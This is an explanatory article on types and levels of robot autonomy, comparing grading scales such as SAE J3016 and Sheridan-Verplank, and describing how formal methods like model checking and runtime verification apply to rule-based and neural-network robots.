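# Types and levels of autonomy in robots, and which can be inspected and formally analysed

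## What do autonomy, inspection and formal analysis mean for a robot?

A robot is a machine that senses its surroundings and acts on them physically. Autonomy is its ability to make its own decisions and act on them without direct human control. Engineers have built some autonomy into cars, spacecraft, household assistants and machines that work in nuclear plants, and in most of these uses a wrong decision can hurt someone. The people who build, license and work beside robots therefore want to know in advance what a robot will decide. For some robots, an engineer can read the decision rules or prove mathematically that they never lead to a given kind of harm, but for others nobody can yet do either for the whole machine.

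*Using Formal Methods for Autonomous Systems* (Luckcuck, 2021) distinguishes a robot's level of autonomy, which is how much of a task it does without a person, from its type of AI, which is how its software reaches a decision. The two can vary separately. A warehouse robot that works without consulting anyone may run on two pages of rules, while a robot that needs permission for every move may use a neural network with billions of parameters to suggest those moves. Luckcuck holds that the type of AI determines which checking techniques are available.

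### Automatic, adaptive and autonomous systems

Much robot behaviour that looks like decision-making arguably isn't. In *Verifiable Autonomous Systems*, Dennis and Fisher distinguish autonomous systems from automatic ones, which follow a script closely, and adaptive ones, which continuously adjust to feedback from their surroundings. Their example is a legged robot that walks in a straight line over tarmac, ice and sand. An automatic version would repeat the same steps on every surface. An adaptive version would take smaller, slower steps on the ice and lift its legs higher on the sand. Dennis and Fisher would still not call that robot autonomous unless it could also leave its line, for instance to examine an object of interest. The robot would make such a detour to pursue a goal, not because the ground required it.

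Fisher, Collins and colleagues make the same distinction between adaptive and autonomous systems in *Verifiable Self-Certifying Autonomous Systems*, by comparing how each responds when a situation repeats. An adaptive system responds in the same way every time, though it may learn to recognise the situation faster. An autonomous system could respond differently after several repeats, or treat its sensors as inaccurate and stop relying on them.

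Dennis and Fisher concede that the boundary is blurry, especially if it is drawn without looking at how the system works inside. They count lane-keeping and obstacle avoidance in a car as essentially adaptive, and the choice of a route as a decision. The distinction is useful here mainly because the mathematics differs. A script is a finite list of actions. Engineers usually describe an adaptive controller with differential equations, which relate quantities such as speed and angle to their rates of change. A choice between goals needs a different kind of mathematics, which depends on the type of AI that makes the choice.

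### Symbolic and sub-symbolic AI

Symbolic AI holds its knowledge as explicit statements and rules. The Care-O-bot, a household robot that researchers at the University of Hertfordshire keep in an ordinary suburban house, works this way. *The fridge door is open*, by Dixon, Webster and colleagues, gives one of its rules. If the fridge door has been open for more than 30 seconds and the robot has not yet alerted the user, the robot turns its light yellow, drives to the living room, turns the light white and announces that the door is open. It then sets a flag recording the alert. Someone who has never programmed can read that rule, say what will trigger it and object to it.

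Nobody can write a rule of the same kind for recognising a fridge in a camera picture. The computer receives the picture as a grid of brightness values that changes with the lighting and viewing angle, and nobody can state which combinations of values make a fridge. Engineers can instead collect many labelled pictures and run a training procedure that adjusts the numbers in a neural network until its outputs match the labels. This is sub-symbolic AI, in which numbers learned from data determine the behaviour. Luckcuck recommends it for problems where people do not understand well how to reach the decision, or cannot easily express it in logic. The disadvantage is that the learned behaviour is hard to understand. The people who train a network specify how it learns but not what it learns, according to the review *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), and methods for finding out afterwards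 have lagged behind what the networks can do.

Symbolic AI also has drawbacks. Somebody has to write all the statements and rules, and some problems are hard to express in this form. The workshop report *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* (2026) describes the choice as a compromise, with symbolic approaches often more transparent and simpler to verify and sub-symbolic ones typically more scalable. These are general tendencies, and Luckcuck likewise says that symbolic systems are "relatively" easier to inspect. A single robot is also likely to contain both, for example rules for planning and a neural network for vision. The control equations of an adaptive system fit neither category neatly, because engineers write them and can read them, but they work on continuous quantities rather than statements that are true or false.

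### Inspection, proof and testing

People often call a robot "verifiable" without distinguishing between inspection, formal analysis and testing, although an engineer can succeed at any one of these and fail at the others. Inspection means examining the system's internal workings to find out what it will decide and why. Formal analysis means stating a property precisely and proving that the system has it. Testing means running the system in chosen situations and observing what it does.

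A network's accuracy can be proved without understanding how the network works. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) trained 151 small transformers (the kind of network behind language models) to pick out the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. Their simplest proof runs a network on all 64⁴ (16,777,216) possible inputs and counts the right answers, without examining its internal workings. The networks were right on 99.92% of inputs on average. The count is a proof because it covers every possible input.

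Gross and colleagues also found that their networks give more weight to larger numbers and copy the number with the most weight. Proofs that use this knowledge need less computation but guarantee less accuracy, because they have to cover the worst case for whatever the explanation leaves out. One that uses part of it needs about 2²⁵ arithmetic operations, roughly four million times fewer than the 2⁴⁷ of the exhaustive count, but guarantees an accuracy of only 95.3%. Another needs about 2²¹ operations and guarantees about 70%. The exhaustive count doesn't require this knowledge, but it is feasible only for tiny networks, so understanding the network is close to indispensable for proofs about larger ones. Four numbers was the longest list for which the count was feasible, and a fifth would raise the number of inputs to more than a billion.

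Conversely, code can be easy to read and still be something a proof tool cannot process, as happened with a model of the Care-O-bot's house. In *Toward Reliable Autonomous Robotic Assistants Through Formal Verification*, Webster, Dixon and colleagues (2015) wanted the model to include a realistic resident. They took a log of one person's activities, with 569 entries over about four and a half days, and converted it into more than 500 if-then rules, such as one that makes the modelled person start preparing food at a certain second. Each rule is a few readable lines, and a simulator ran the whole set in ten seconds. The proof tool could not process it, because the translated model needed more than the 255 distinct names that the tool allows in one list, so Webster and colleagues had to cut the log to its first 21 hours. Another tool might have avoided this limit, but the rules' readability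 did not help. The deeper obstacle is the number of situations, as the worked example below shows.

Inspection can also mislead. One way to read a language model is to train simpler networks to stand in for its layers, built so that only a few units are active at once and a person can name each one. *The Misery of Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ladner and Althoff, 2026) tested this on five families of models and found that changes to the input that barely affected its meaning could change which named features were dominant, and so change the explanation. The paper's remedy is a proven upper limit on how unfaithful the substitute can be under such changes. The limit matters because the substitute, unlike the fridge rule, is only an approximation of what actually runs.

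Edsger Dijkstra said in 1969 that "Testing shows the presence, not the absence of bugs", a line that Azaiez, Anisi and colleagues (2025) quote in *Revisiting Formal Methods for Autonomous Robots*. Tests can still find many bugs. Luckcuck cites a robot whose field test revealed 33, all but one of which engineers could reproduce in a crude simulation. But a test covers only the runs that somebody thought of, and Luckcuck, Farrell and colleagues (2019) argue in *Formal Specification and Verification of Autonomous Robotic Systems* that tests and simulations alone cannot provide enough evidence to certify an autonomous robot.

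### The main formal methods

Formal methods are mathematical techniques for specifying systems and for proving or checking their properties. They start from a specification, a precise statement of what the system must or must not do. Verification checks the system against the specification, while validation checks whether the system meets people's actual need. For example, a robot that always drives to the living room and makes its announcement there passes verification against the fridge rule, but it fails validation on any evening when the user is in the bedroom.

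In model checking, an engineer describes the system as a finite set of states and the possible steps between them, and a program searches every reachable state for a violation of the property being checked. *Towards Bridging the Gap between High-Level Reasoning and Execution on Robots* (2024) traces the method to Clarke and Emerson and to Queille and Sifakis. Building the model is laborious, but the search is automatic, so the method is fairly easy to use once the model exists.

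Theorem proving derives the property by logical steps that a computer checks. It can handle infinitely many states, such as every possible distance between a robot and a wall, but it takes more skill, and the result is harder to explain to people who don't know the mathematics. Some tools automate much of the work. Dafny, a programming language with a built-in prover, can establish that a program meets its specification in all possible executions (*Safe-ROS*, 2025). Luckcuck describes how researchers used Dafny to prove three safety properties of the grasping algorithm for a robotic arm on a satellite that collects space debris.

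In runtime verification, a monitor compares the robot's behaviour with a formal specification while the robot is operating. If the behaviour violates the specification, the monitor can log the fault, alert a person or put the robot into a safe stop. The monitor checks only the current run, and it uses some memory and processor time.

In formal synthesis, the engineer writes the specification first, and a program then derives a controller that satisfies it. This saves writing the controller by hand, but it makes the specification more important, because a mistake there becomes part of the robot's controller.

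Azaiez and colleagues counted the formal methods used in 181 papers on autonomous robots from 2007 to 2024. Model checking appears in 130 papers, runtime verification in 24, theorem proving in 18, plan synthesis in 17 and controller synthesis in 15. The team searched for the first three methods by name, so the comparison with other methods is rough. Only 31 of the papers apply a formal method to a sub-symbolic component, though the number per year has been rising since 2018.

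### A worked example: a robot that stops near people

Most properties in that literature are written in temporal logic, which adds operators for time to ordinary logic. The robot's history is treated as a sequence of moments, each with a list of the facts true at it. "Always A", written □A, holds at a moment if A is true then and at every later moment. "Next A", written ○A, holds at a moment if A is true at the one immediately after.

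One example is a robot with two modes, stop and move, and a person who is either near or far. The two modes and two positions give four states. At each step, the controller reads the person's position and sets the mode for the next step to stop if the person is near or move if the person is far. The person may arrive or leave at any step. The robot starts in stop mode with the person far.

| State now | Mode at the next step | Possible next states |
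|---|---|---|
| stop, far | move | (move, far) or (move, near) |
| move, far | move | (move, far) or (move, near) |
| move, near | stop | (stop, far) or (stop, near) |
| stop, near | stop | (stop, far) or (stop, near) |

An obvious safety requirement, "always, if the person is near then the robot is stopped", or □(near → stop), fails because the person can arrive while the robot is moving. A model checker would return a run such as (stop, far), (move, far), (move, near). A run that breaks the property is called a counterexample, and it is often the most useful thing a model checker produces, because an engineer can replay it and see what went wrong. The controller is not at fault here, because the requirement allows no time to react, and if a person can appear at any moment, only a robot that never moves can satisfy it.

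The requirement "always, if the person is near then the robot is stopped at the next step", or □(near → ○stop), holds. Two lines of the table prove it, because the person is near in only two states and the robot is stopped in every state that can follow them. This requirement is weaker, since the person may spend one step beside a moving robot. Whether that is acceptable depends on how long a step lasts and how fast the robot travels. The proof covers neither, so the question has to be settled by validation.

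The engineer could also meet the stronger requirement by adding a third position, "approaching", between far and near, and making the robot stop for that too. If nobody can get from far to near without spending at least one step approaching, the robot has always stopped by the time a person is near. The proof now depends on this assumption about how people move, which fails if somebody steps out of a doorway right beside the robot.

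### State explosion

Two modes and two positions make four states. Adding a second person who can be near or far makes eight, and every further yes-or-no fact doubles the total. The 59 sensors in the Care-O-bot's house would allow 2⁵⁹ combinations, about 576 quadrillion, even if each were only on or off. Most of these can never occur, and a model checker visits only the reachable ones, but exponential growth soon produces too many states for any computer to check, a problem called state explosion.

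Webster and colleagues kept the robot's 31 default rules and gave the modelled resident more and more to do. Each time, they checked several properties, including that the robot eventually goes to the kitchen after the resident tells it to.

| What the modelled person can do | States searched | Memory | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 options, including doing nothing | 302,160 | 399 MB | 9.9 s |
| 26 separate activities | 1,122,836 | 1,223 MB | 107 s |
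| 133 combinations of overlapping activities | 4,470,619 | 5,354 MB | 872 s |

The robot's rules are deterministic, so all this growth comes from the human. Even a robot with simple, readable rules can take a lot of computation to analyse if it works among people who do many different things.

Engineers limit state explosion mainly by leaving detail out of the model. Dixon and colleagues, who translated the same 31 behaviours by hand for a different model checker, represented a 60-minute timer only at quarter-hour marks and dropped shorter delays. This left 130,593 reachable states, and they checked each of seven properties in under 13 seconds. Some tools also save space by storing one formula that describes a large set of states instead of listing each state. Neither method removes the exponential growth, and every simplification makes the model of the house slightly less accurate.

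### The reality gap

The reality gap is the difference between the model used in a proof and the world the robot operates in. Roboticists who train robots in simulation use the same term for the mismatch between simulator and world, which *The Reality Gap in Robotics* (2025) attributes to the approximations in every simulation.

Two studies of the Care-O-bot reached opposite results because they used different models. Webster and colleagues proved that the robot, once told to go to the kitchen, eventually gets there. Dixon and colleagues checked the corresponding property on the same behaviours and found it false. Neither made an error. In Webster and colleagues' simple model, only the person could trigger anything, and the doorbell never rang. Dixon and colleagues let the doorbell, the television and the fridge door change at any moment, and they also modelled the priorities by which one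 behaviour can interrupt another. Answering the door has priority 70 and going to the kitchen has priority 40, so a visitor can keep the robot from reaching the kitchen. Since the doorbell can ring in real use, the user learns more about the robot on this point from the failed proof.

Other gaps are harder to see in a list of rules. Webster and colleagues assumed that every sensor is always right. In the worked example, "stop" takes effect at once, whereas a real robot needs some distance to brake. Fisher and colleagues hold that no finite model can capture the real world accurately. They suggest simplifying the world and refining the simplification where it proves wrong, testing very widely, or monitoring the robot as it runs. A monitor for the worked example could halt the robot if the event that the proof rules out happens, which is that a person is suddenly near without having approached.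 Many builders also restrict the robot's surroundings to fit the model. According to *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems*, most deployed autonomous systems work in bounded settings, such as a fenced solar farm.

The monitor still needs a correct report of whether a person is "near". If the robot has only one sensor for this, both the controller and the monitor fail when that sensor misses someone. With a laser scanner, "near" can mean a distance below some threshold. With a camera and a neural network, it depends on which patterns of brightness values count as a person, and nobody has a formula for that. *Making Embodied AI Reliable* (2026) regards the lack of such meaningful abstractions as the fundamental constraint on formal verification of robots that use learned perception, and considers an end-to-end proof of the system computationally intractable.

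## How is the degree of autonomy graded?

A robot that stops when somebody comes near and restarts by itself once the way is clear has a higher level of autonomy than one that waits for a person to restart it, even if both use the same sensors and the same kind of rules. Engineers and psychologists have proposed many scales for grading autonomy, but as Luckcuck notes, none is universally used. Because the scales measure different things, such as who makes a decision, how often the robot needs help or how difficult its surroundings are, a grade such as "level 4" means little without the name of the scale.

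### Ten levels for a single decision

Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank published an early and influential ten-level scale in 1978. They wrote it for undersea teleoperation, in which a person at the surface controls a machine under water. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) gives a short version, which is roughly as follows.

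| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Offers no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Offers a complete set of options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Suggests one option |
| 5 | Carries out its suggestion if the person approves |
| 6 | Gives the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if asked |
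| 9 | Acts, and itself determines whether to inform the person |
| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the person |

The scale measures how authority over one decision is divided between the person and the computer. The sharpest change comes between levels 5 and 6, because if the person doesn't answer, a level 5 computer does nothing while a level 6 computer goes ahead. Levels 7 to 9 all leave the decision to the computer and differ only in how much the person hears about it afterwards. Luckcuck considers the wording neutral enough that the levels may suit machines other than undersea ones.

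Mica Endsley and David Kaber revised the scale in 1999. Their version also has ten levels, but each level specifies whether the person, the computer or both monitor the situation, generate options, select one and carry it out. At the "batch processing" level, for example, the person generates the options and selects one, and the computer carries it out. This breakdown makes it easier to see what changes from one level to the next, though each system still gets a single number.

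### Separate grades for separate functions

Parasuraman and colleagues replace the single number with separate grades for four functions that a person or machine can perform: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do and carrying out the action. A designer grades each function from low to high. A search robot might collect camera pictures, pick out likely survivors and climb stairs by itself, but leave a person to decide whether it should enter a damaged building. That robot is low on deciding and high on the other three functions. Averaging the four grades would hide what matters most to the rescue team, that the robot won't enter without permission.

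This model is meant to help designers choose what to automate, and a high grade is not a goal in itself. Parasuraman and colleagues advise designers to judge each choice first by its effects on the people involved, including their workload, awareness of the situation, tendency to trust the machine too readily and loss of skills they no longer practise. Designers should then consider the automation's reliability and the consequences of a wrong decision.

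Jenay Beer, Arthur Fisk and Wendy Rogers adapted the idea to human-robot interaction in 2014. They define ten levels, from manual operation to full autonomy, according to whether the human or the robot performs the sensing, the planning and the acting. At one intermediate level, "shared control with robot initiative", the robot performs all three functions but can ask a person for help when it has difficulty.

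None of these scales accounts for the difficulty of a robot's task or surroundings. ALFUS (Autonomy Levels for Unmanned Systems), a framework that Hui-Min Huang and colleagues developed at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, does so with three axes: independence from humans, mission complexity and environmental complexity. A robot that cleans the floor of an empty hall every night without help would be high on the first axis and low on the other two. A rescue robot that needs frequent instructions in a collapsed building might be the reverse. The framework shows how the two differ, but calling one "more autonomous" still requires deciding how much each axis counts.

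### The SAE levels for road vehicles

The best-known levels today are those for road vehicles. SAE International, an association of engineers that writes vehicle standards, defines six in its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), usually called J3016. Standards catalogues list the April 2021 edition as current. The International Organization for Standardization has marked its equivalent, ISO/SAE's *Taxonomy and definitions for terms related to driving automation systems* (2021), for revision.

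| Level | What the system does | What the person does |
|---|---|---|
| 0, no driving automation | At most warns or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
| 1, driver assistance | Controls either steering or speed | Does the rest and supervises |
| 2, partial | Controls both steering and speed | Watches the road and supervises |
| 3, conditional | Drives, under set conditions | Need not supervise, but must take over on request |
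| 4, high | Drives under set conditions, and brings the vehicle to a safe state if it cannot continue | Need not supervise or take over |
| 5, full | As level 4, wherever a typically skilled driver could reasonably drive | Need not supervise or take over |

The "set conditions" are the operational design domain, which may cover road types, weather, speed, lighting and area. Levels 3 and 4 differ in who responds when the system fails or is about to leave that domain. At level 3 a person has to respond, either by driving on or by bringing the vehicle to a safe stop. At level 4 the system responds itself, for example by pulling onto the shoulder and turning on the hazard lights.

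Level 5 is called "full" automation, but the driving task in J3016 excludes choosing a destination and deciding when to travel. SAE International avoids the word "autonomous", partly because even the most advanced driving systems obey their users' commands and so do not govern themselves.

According to SAE International, the levels are also nominal rather than ordinal, meaning that the numbers name different divisions of work and do not rank the levels by merit or technical sophistication. Airport shuttles on enclosed tracks have operated at level 4 for decades, but a level 3 system for open roads, mixed traffic and bad weather needs much more advanced technology.

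According to SAE International, no complete set of tests could establish a vehicle's level, because the level describes what the manufacturer designed the system to do and what it expects the user to do. A level 4 prototype is still level 4 when a test driver sits ready to take the wheel, and a level 5 system doesn't automatically drop to level 4 when it meets one road it can't handle. The level is part of the specification, so it doesn't prove what the vehicle will do, and somebody still has to check that the vehicle meets the specification.

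### Level and scope

Fisher, Mascardi and colleagues (2020), in *Towards a Framework for Certification of Reliable Autonomous Systems*, use seven grades to compare robots in different fields: no autonomy, low autonomy, assistance systems, partial autonomy, conditional autonomy, high autonomy and full autonomy. The grades roughly follow the SAE levels, with "low autonomy" added. It covers systems that do straightforward but non-trivial tasks by themselves, with nobody on standby. At each of the next three grades, a person has to share control, keep watch or be ready to step in. Because the grade also depends on how difficult the task is, a system with low autonomy can need less human attention than one with conditional autonomy.

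Fisher and colleagues deal with part of this problem by separating the level of autonomy from its scope, the range of functions the system can perform by itself. They compare a robot vacuum cleaner that can cross a room and avoid obstacles with one that can also schedule its cleaning so that it doesn't disturb the household. The second has greater scope, but both could have the same level of autonomy if neither ever needs help with what it does.

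Widening a robot's scope can lower its level of autonomy. For example, adding scheduling to the first cleaner would widen its scope, but would lower its level if the software often had to ask the owner what to do. Designers can also narrow the scope on purpose to reach a higher level. Fisher and colleagues found this so common among the systems they compared that they considered scope more useful than level for telling the systems apart.

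Scope is what the robot can do, while the operational design domain is where and when it can do it. The airport shuttle has a narrow scope because it only carries people along a fixed route, and a narrow domain because barriers keep everyone else off that route. SAE International acknowledges that the operating conditions and the division of work are logically separate, and that its six levels combine them for simplicity. An accurate description of a vehicle at levels 1 to 4 must give its domain as well as its level.

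### Two mathematical definitions

The scales so far rely on verbal descriptions, which people can apply differently. *Towards a Taxonomy of Autonomous Systems*, by Kugele, Petrovska and Gerostathopoulos, instead defines four grades from the record of a user's inputs. The input u(t) is whatever the user sends to the system at time step t, which may be nothing. The paper's examples for the upper three grades are also vacuum cleaners.

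| Grade | Definition | Example |
|---|---|---|
| A0, non-autonomous | The user sends something at every step | A robot under remote control |
| A1, intermittent autonomous | After any step, there will be a later step with input and a later step without | A cleaner that sometimes gets stuck and needs a person |
| A2, eventually autonomous | After some step, the user never sends anything again | A cleaner that learns to cross each type of floor without getting stuck |
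| A3, fully autonomous | The user never sends anything, apart from an initial goal | A cleaner in a room with only the floors and obstacles its makers planned for |

The last example shows that a robot's grade depends on its setting. The same cleaner could go from A3 to A1 when its owner buys a thick rug. Each function is also graded separately, since a car may drive itself but leave the choice of radio station to the passengers. Learning is the usual way to reach A2, but the definitions do not require it, and Kugele and colleagues concede that an alarm clock technically qualifies for A2 or A3.

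Grade A1 includes both a robot that needs input every other minute and one that needs it once in a million minutes, or about every 1.9 years. To distinguish them, Kugele and colleagues calculate α, the share of steps without input over a finite period. The first robot has an α of 0.5 and the second an α of 0.999999. But every input counts equally, so a tap on a "continue" button counts as much as an hour's worth of detailed instructions sent in one message.

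A drawback of this precision is that the definitions of A2 and A3 refer to all future time, so no finite trial can confirm them. A robot that has worked for a year without help may still need some tomorrow. An engineer could prove that a model of the robot never needs help, but the result would depend on the model's assumptions about the surroundings, as with the robot that stops near people.

Antsaklis, in *Autonomy and Metrics of Autonomy*, starts from what a system achieves. A system is autonomous with respect to a set of goals and a set of uncertainties if it can achieve all those goals in the presence of all those uncertainties without outside intervention. The level of autonomy L is then a product:

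L = (measure of the goals) × (measure of the uncertainties)

A cruise control that holds a car's speed on steep hills has a higher level of autonomy than one that manages only gentle slopes, because it achieves the same goal under more uncertainty. By the same reasoning, an airport train, which encounters few unexpected situations, has a lower level than a car that can drive itself across a city. The SAE levels would not necessarily distinguish the train from the car, since both could be level 4.

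Antsaklis deliberately defines autonomy without reference to how the system achieves its goals. Antsaklis notes that Beer, Fisk and Rogers's definitions are similar in referring to goals and outside help, but that they also cover how the goals are achieved. Under Antsaklis's definition, two robots that do the same work equally well get the same score whatever type of AI they use, so an engineer cannot tell from the score which checking techniques will work.

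The formula requires numbers for the goals and uncertainties, and neither has a natural unit. Antsaklis illustrates it with the SAE levels, assuming the same driving goals at every level and scoring them 10. With uncertainty scores of 0.1, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10 for levels 0 to 5, level 4 scores 80 and level 5 scores 100. Antsaklis then replaces uncertainty with the help each level needs, and divides the goal score by it. With help scores of 10, 8, 6, 4, 2 and 0.1, level 4 scores 5 and level 5 scores 100. Both calculations rank the levels in the same order, but level 5 is 1.25 times as autonomous as level 4 in the first and 20 times in the second. The formula is useful for comparing systems that differ in one respect, such as the two cruise controls, but its value as a general measurement depends on how well the numbers are chosen.

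### One warehouse vehicle on three scales

Suppose a vehicle carries shelves around a closed warehouse. It receives jobs from software, plans its own routes and steers around small obstacles. Workers can look up its route on a screen. If a fallen pallet blocks the aisle, the vehicle stops safely and calls a worker, who decides what to do and moves the pallet. This happens twice in an eight-hour shift and takes a minute each time.

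| Scale | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Sheridan and Verplank | 8 while driving, 1 while blocked | It chooses routes and reports them only if asked, but offers no options for dealing with the pallet |
| SAE J3016, by analogy | 4 | It drives in set conditions and stops safely by itself |
| A0 to A3 | A1 | It will keep needing a person from time to time |

Sheridan and Verplank's scale gives the vehicle two grades because it describes one decision at a time. The other two scales each give one grade, but those grades have different implications for whether the vehicle needs people. Kugele and colleagues match SAE level 4 to their own A3, full autonomy, but this vehicle is SAE level 4 and only A1. The mismatch arises because SAE separates levels 3 and 4 by whether a person has to step in to get the vehicle to a safe state, while the A grades depend on whether a person has to step in for any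 reason, including to get the shelves delivered.

Small changes to the vehicle affect the grades differently. If it relied on a worker at a remote desk to bring it to a safe stop, its SAE level would fall to 3, but it would remain A1. If its calls for help fell from two a shift to two a year, which might matter more to the owner, only α would change, rising from about 0.996 to almost 1.

Under Fisher and colleagues' seven grades, the vehicle could have "conditional autonomy", because somebody must be prepared to respond to its request, or "high autonomy", because the operator may safely leave it alone. SAE International does not necessarily count a person who helps a vehicle in this way as its driver. The 2021 revision of its J3016 standard introduced terms for remote assistance and remote driving, which an interview in SAE International's *SAE revises levels of driving automation* (2021)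 describes as one of the more important changes. But J3016 covers only roads open to the public, and Luckcuck warns that reusing levels outside the setting they were written for can cause confusion.

### The case against levels

The best-known criticism of levels comes from the Defense Science Board, a committee that advises the US defense secretary. Its report *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012) recommended that the Department of Defense abandon them. The board's task force had reviewed many department-funded studies on levels of autonomy and found them "not particularly helpful to the autonomy design process".

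The Defense Science Board objected first that levels focus attention on the computer, although a mission's success depends on how the computer and its operators work together. It also argued that a mission consists of many functions, some simultaneous, and people may control some while the computer controls others. An uncrewed aircraft might follow its route automatically while a person points its camera. Such a system is at several levels at once, and the mix changes between take-off, patrol and landing. Sheridan's levels had described the interaction between operator and computer at a given moment, but the board said military planners had turned them into a series of stages for developing whole vehicles.

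According to the board, the result was brittle machines that needed extra staff whenever conditions changed. In one of its examples, planners had expected drones to fly 20 patrols at a time, but commanders came to demand 85, around the clock, and it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single patrol. This is good evidence that adding autonomous functions does not always save labour. It is weaker evidence against levels of autonomy, because the board also blamed poor design and hurried deployment in wartime.

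The board proposed that designers instead examine three things about each system: which functions the computer performs for each kind of user, from vehicle operator to mission commander; how that allocation changes during the mission; and what the whole system loses for each gain, such as becoming less adaptable as it becomes more efficient. The idea had some influence inside the department. *DoD Autonomy Roadmap* (Bornstein, 2015), a briefing to the defence industry, repeated the board's definition of autonomy and its three-part framework.

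*The Seven Deadly Myths of "Autonomous Systems"* (Bradshaw, Hoffman and colleagues, 2013) responds to the board's report and extends its argument. The first myth it describes is that autonomy has only one dimension. The paper distinguishes self-sufficiency, a machine's ability to manage without help, from self-directedness, its freedom from outside control. Early Mars rovers were more self-sufficient than self-directed. NASA did not fully use their capabilities for autonomous action because a failure would have been so costly, and a large team of engineers directed them closely instead. A machine that is more self-directed than self-sufficient is more dangerous, because it is free to act in situations it can't handle.

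The second myth that Bradshaw and colleagues list is that levels of autonomy are a sound scientific basis for planning development. Besides the board's reasons, they argue that it isn't always clear which of two actions is "higher", and that levels treat very different kinds of work, such as reasoning and acting, as equivalent. They also say that levels give designers too little guidance and ignore teamwork, in which each member does a share of the work and helps the others perform better. Most of the remaining myths concern the beliefs that machines can simply replace people and that full autonomy is always desirable.

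These objections are strong against any scale that gives a whole robot one number and treats a higher number as progress. The warehouse vehicle supports two of them, because it operated at two of Sheridan and Verplank's levels in one shift and its SAE level did not reflect how often it needed help. The objections are weaker against Parasuraman and colleagues' four separate grades and the three axes of ALFUS, which already use more than one dimension.

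### Levels as a division of responsibility

SAE International gives different reasons for having levels. The first it lists is to clarify the role of the human driver, if there is one, while the system is switched on. Others are to help lawmakers and standards writers settle what their rules cover, and to give everyone a shared shorthand. For example, the difference between levels 2 and 3 bears directly on whether it is acceptable for a driver to read a book on the motorway.

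Several features of J3016 suit this purpose and avoid some of the board's objections. A level applies to a driving feature while it is in use, not to the car, so one car may offer level 1 cruise control, level 2 assistance on highways, level 3 driving in traffic jams and level 4 parking. SAE International also forbids fractional levels such as 2.5. A level of 2.5 would leave the person in the driving seat unsure who is supposed to be watching the road, even if a developer found it a reasonable description of progress.

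The board wanted designers to state explicitly how they divide functions and responsibilities between human and computer. Bradshaw and colleagues likewise insist that only people can be responsible for the consequences of a machine's actions. They object mainly to using levels as a plan for building machines. J3016 states explicitly that its levels do not rank systems by merit or sophistication.

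SAE International says that the roles its levels assign are technical, not legal, so a court may divide liability differently. The roles also describe what people are supposed to do, which may differ from what they actually do. A level 3 user who falls asleep at the wheel is still the person who is supposed to take over on request. A regulator can use the level to establish who should have responded, but needs other evidence, such as trials with real drivers, to judge whether people will respond in time.

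## Does more autonomy make formal analysis harder?

A level of autonomy describes how much of the work a person does, but not how the machine does the rest. An engineer has to examine how the machine works to prove anything about its decisions, so two machines at the same level can differ completely in what an engineer can prove about them. The level still matters indirectly, because removing the person adds requirements and takes away someone who handled situations the engineers hadn't foreseen.

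### Supervision and type of AI in four machines

According to Tesla's support page *Full Self-Driving (Supervised)*, the driver-assistance system of that name can steer, change lanes and negotiate junctions almost anywhere, but the driver remains responsible for the car's speed and control at all times. The news site TechSpot still classed the system as level 2 in August 2026. The system's core is a neural network that learns to imitate good human driving. Tesla's *Article 39*, a page on the system's regulatory status, lists this learning approach first among the system's incompatibilities with the United Nations rules for driver assistance.

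Waymo's robotaxis also rely on learned models, but they operate at level 4, within mapped areas and without a human driver.

The simplest robots that work unsupervised mow lawns or vacuum floors. Fisher and colleagues list typical rules for them: keep below a maximum speed, turn away from obstacles, stay inside the electric fence and stop if anything is faulty. The owner maintains the machine and frees it when it gets stuck.

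A machine that a person supervises closely can also run on rules. *Engineering Reliable Autonomous Systems* describes DAISY, a prototype robot-assisted system for sorting patients in a hospital emergency department. It suggests diagnoses and investigations by applying clinicians' rules to a patient's vital signs, symptoms and other details. A clinician makes the final judgement.

| | Explicit rules | Neural network |
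|---|---|---|
| A person supervises | DAISY | Tesla's Full Self-Driving (Supervised) |
| Nobody supervises | Robot lawnmower | Waymo's robotaxis |

The table is a simplification, since any of these machines may contain some software of the other type. Even so, the lawnmower's four rules are easier to read than Tesla's network, although the mower works unsupervised and Tesla's system is supervised. An engineer could list the mower's modes, as for the robot that stops near people, and check that every detected fault leads to a stop. Fisher and colleagues consider all the main verification techniques suitable for such robots, but say that developers often think them not worth the effort because so little can go wrong. That seems truer of a vacuum cleaner than of a mower, which has blades. DAISY's designers made its reasoning open to examination so that clinicians could compare it with their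 own.

The main public evidence for the robotaxis is their driving record. Waymo's *Demonstrably Safe AI For Autonomous Driving* (2025) reports well over 100 million fully autonomous miles, with less than a tenth as many serious-injury crashes as human drivers have. This is strong statistical evidence of safety, and no formal proof about a whole robotaxi covers nearly as many real situations. But because it comes from testing and use, it applies to the roads and software versions that produced it.

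The same model of car can appear at two levels. In May 2026, Texas began enforcing a law that requires operators of driverless vehicles to certify them as level 4. The Next Web's *Tesla has 42 robotaxis in Texas. Waymo has 577* (2026) reported that Tesla had certified 42 vehicles, after telling regulators that most of its cars were level 2, and had not disclosed how it reached level 4. Teslarati's *Tesla’s Cybercab fleet just had its biggest day ever* (2026) reported that Tesla had registered 1,507 vehicles for driverless operation in Texas by 17 November, including 734 Model Ys, a car it also sells to the public. The robotaxis may run different software from owners' cars. But moving a car from level 2 to level 4 changes who is responsible for watching the road, and does not by itself make a neural network easier or harder to analyse.

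### Why complexity follows scope

Fisher and colleagues also compare systems by the complexity of their decisions, meaning how much information determines what the system does in a given situation. Complexity is low if the action follows directly from the sensors, as in "if there is an obstacle to the left, then move to the right". It is medium or high if the software relies on extensive models of its surroundings, such as maps and rule books. It is very high if the software also learns from its past decisions, so that after a while even its designer can't predict its behaviour with certainty. Outsiders usually can't tell how complex the decisions are by watching the machine. Five of the systems they compare are robots:

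| Robot | Scope of autonomy | Expected future level | Complexity of decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vacuum cleaner | low | high | low |
| Driverless train | low to medium | full | medium |
| Uncrewed aircraft | medium | full | high |
| Self-driving car | medium to high | full | high |
| Home assistant | high | high | very high |

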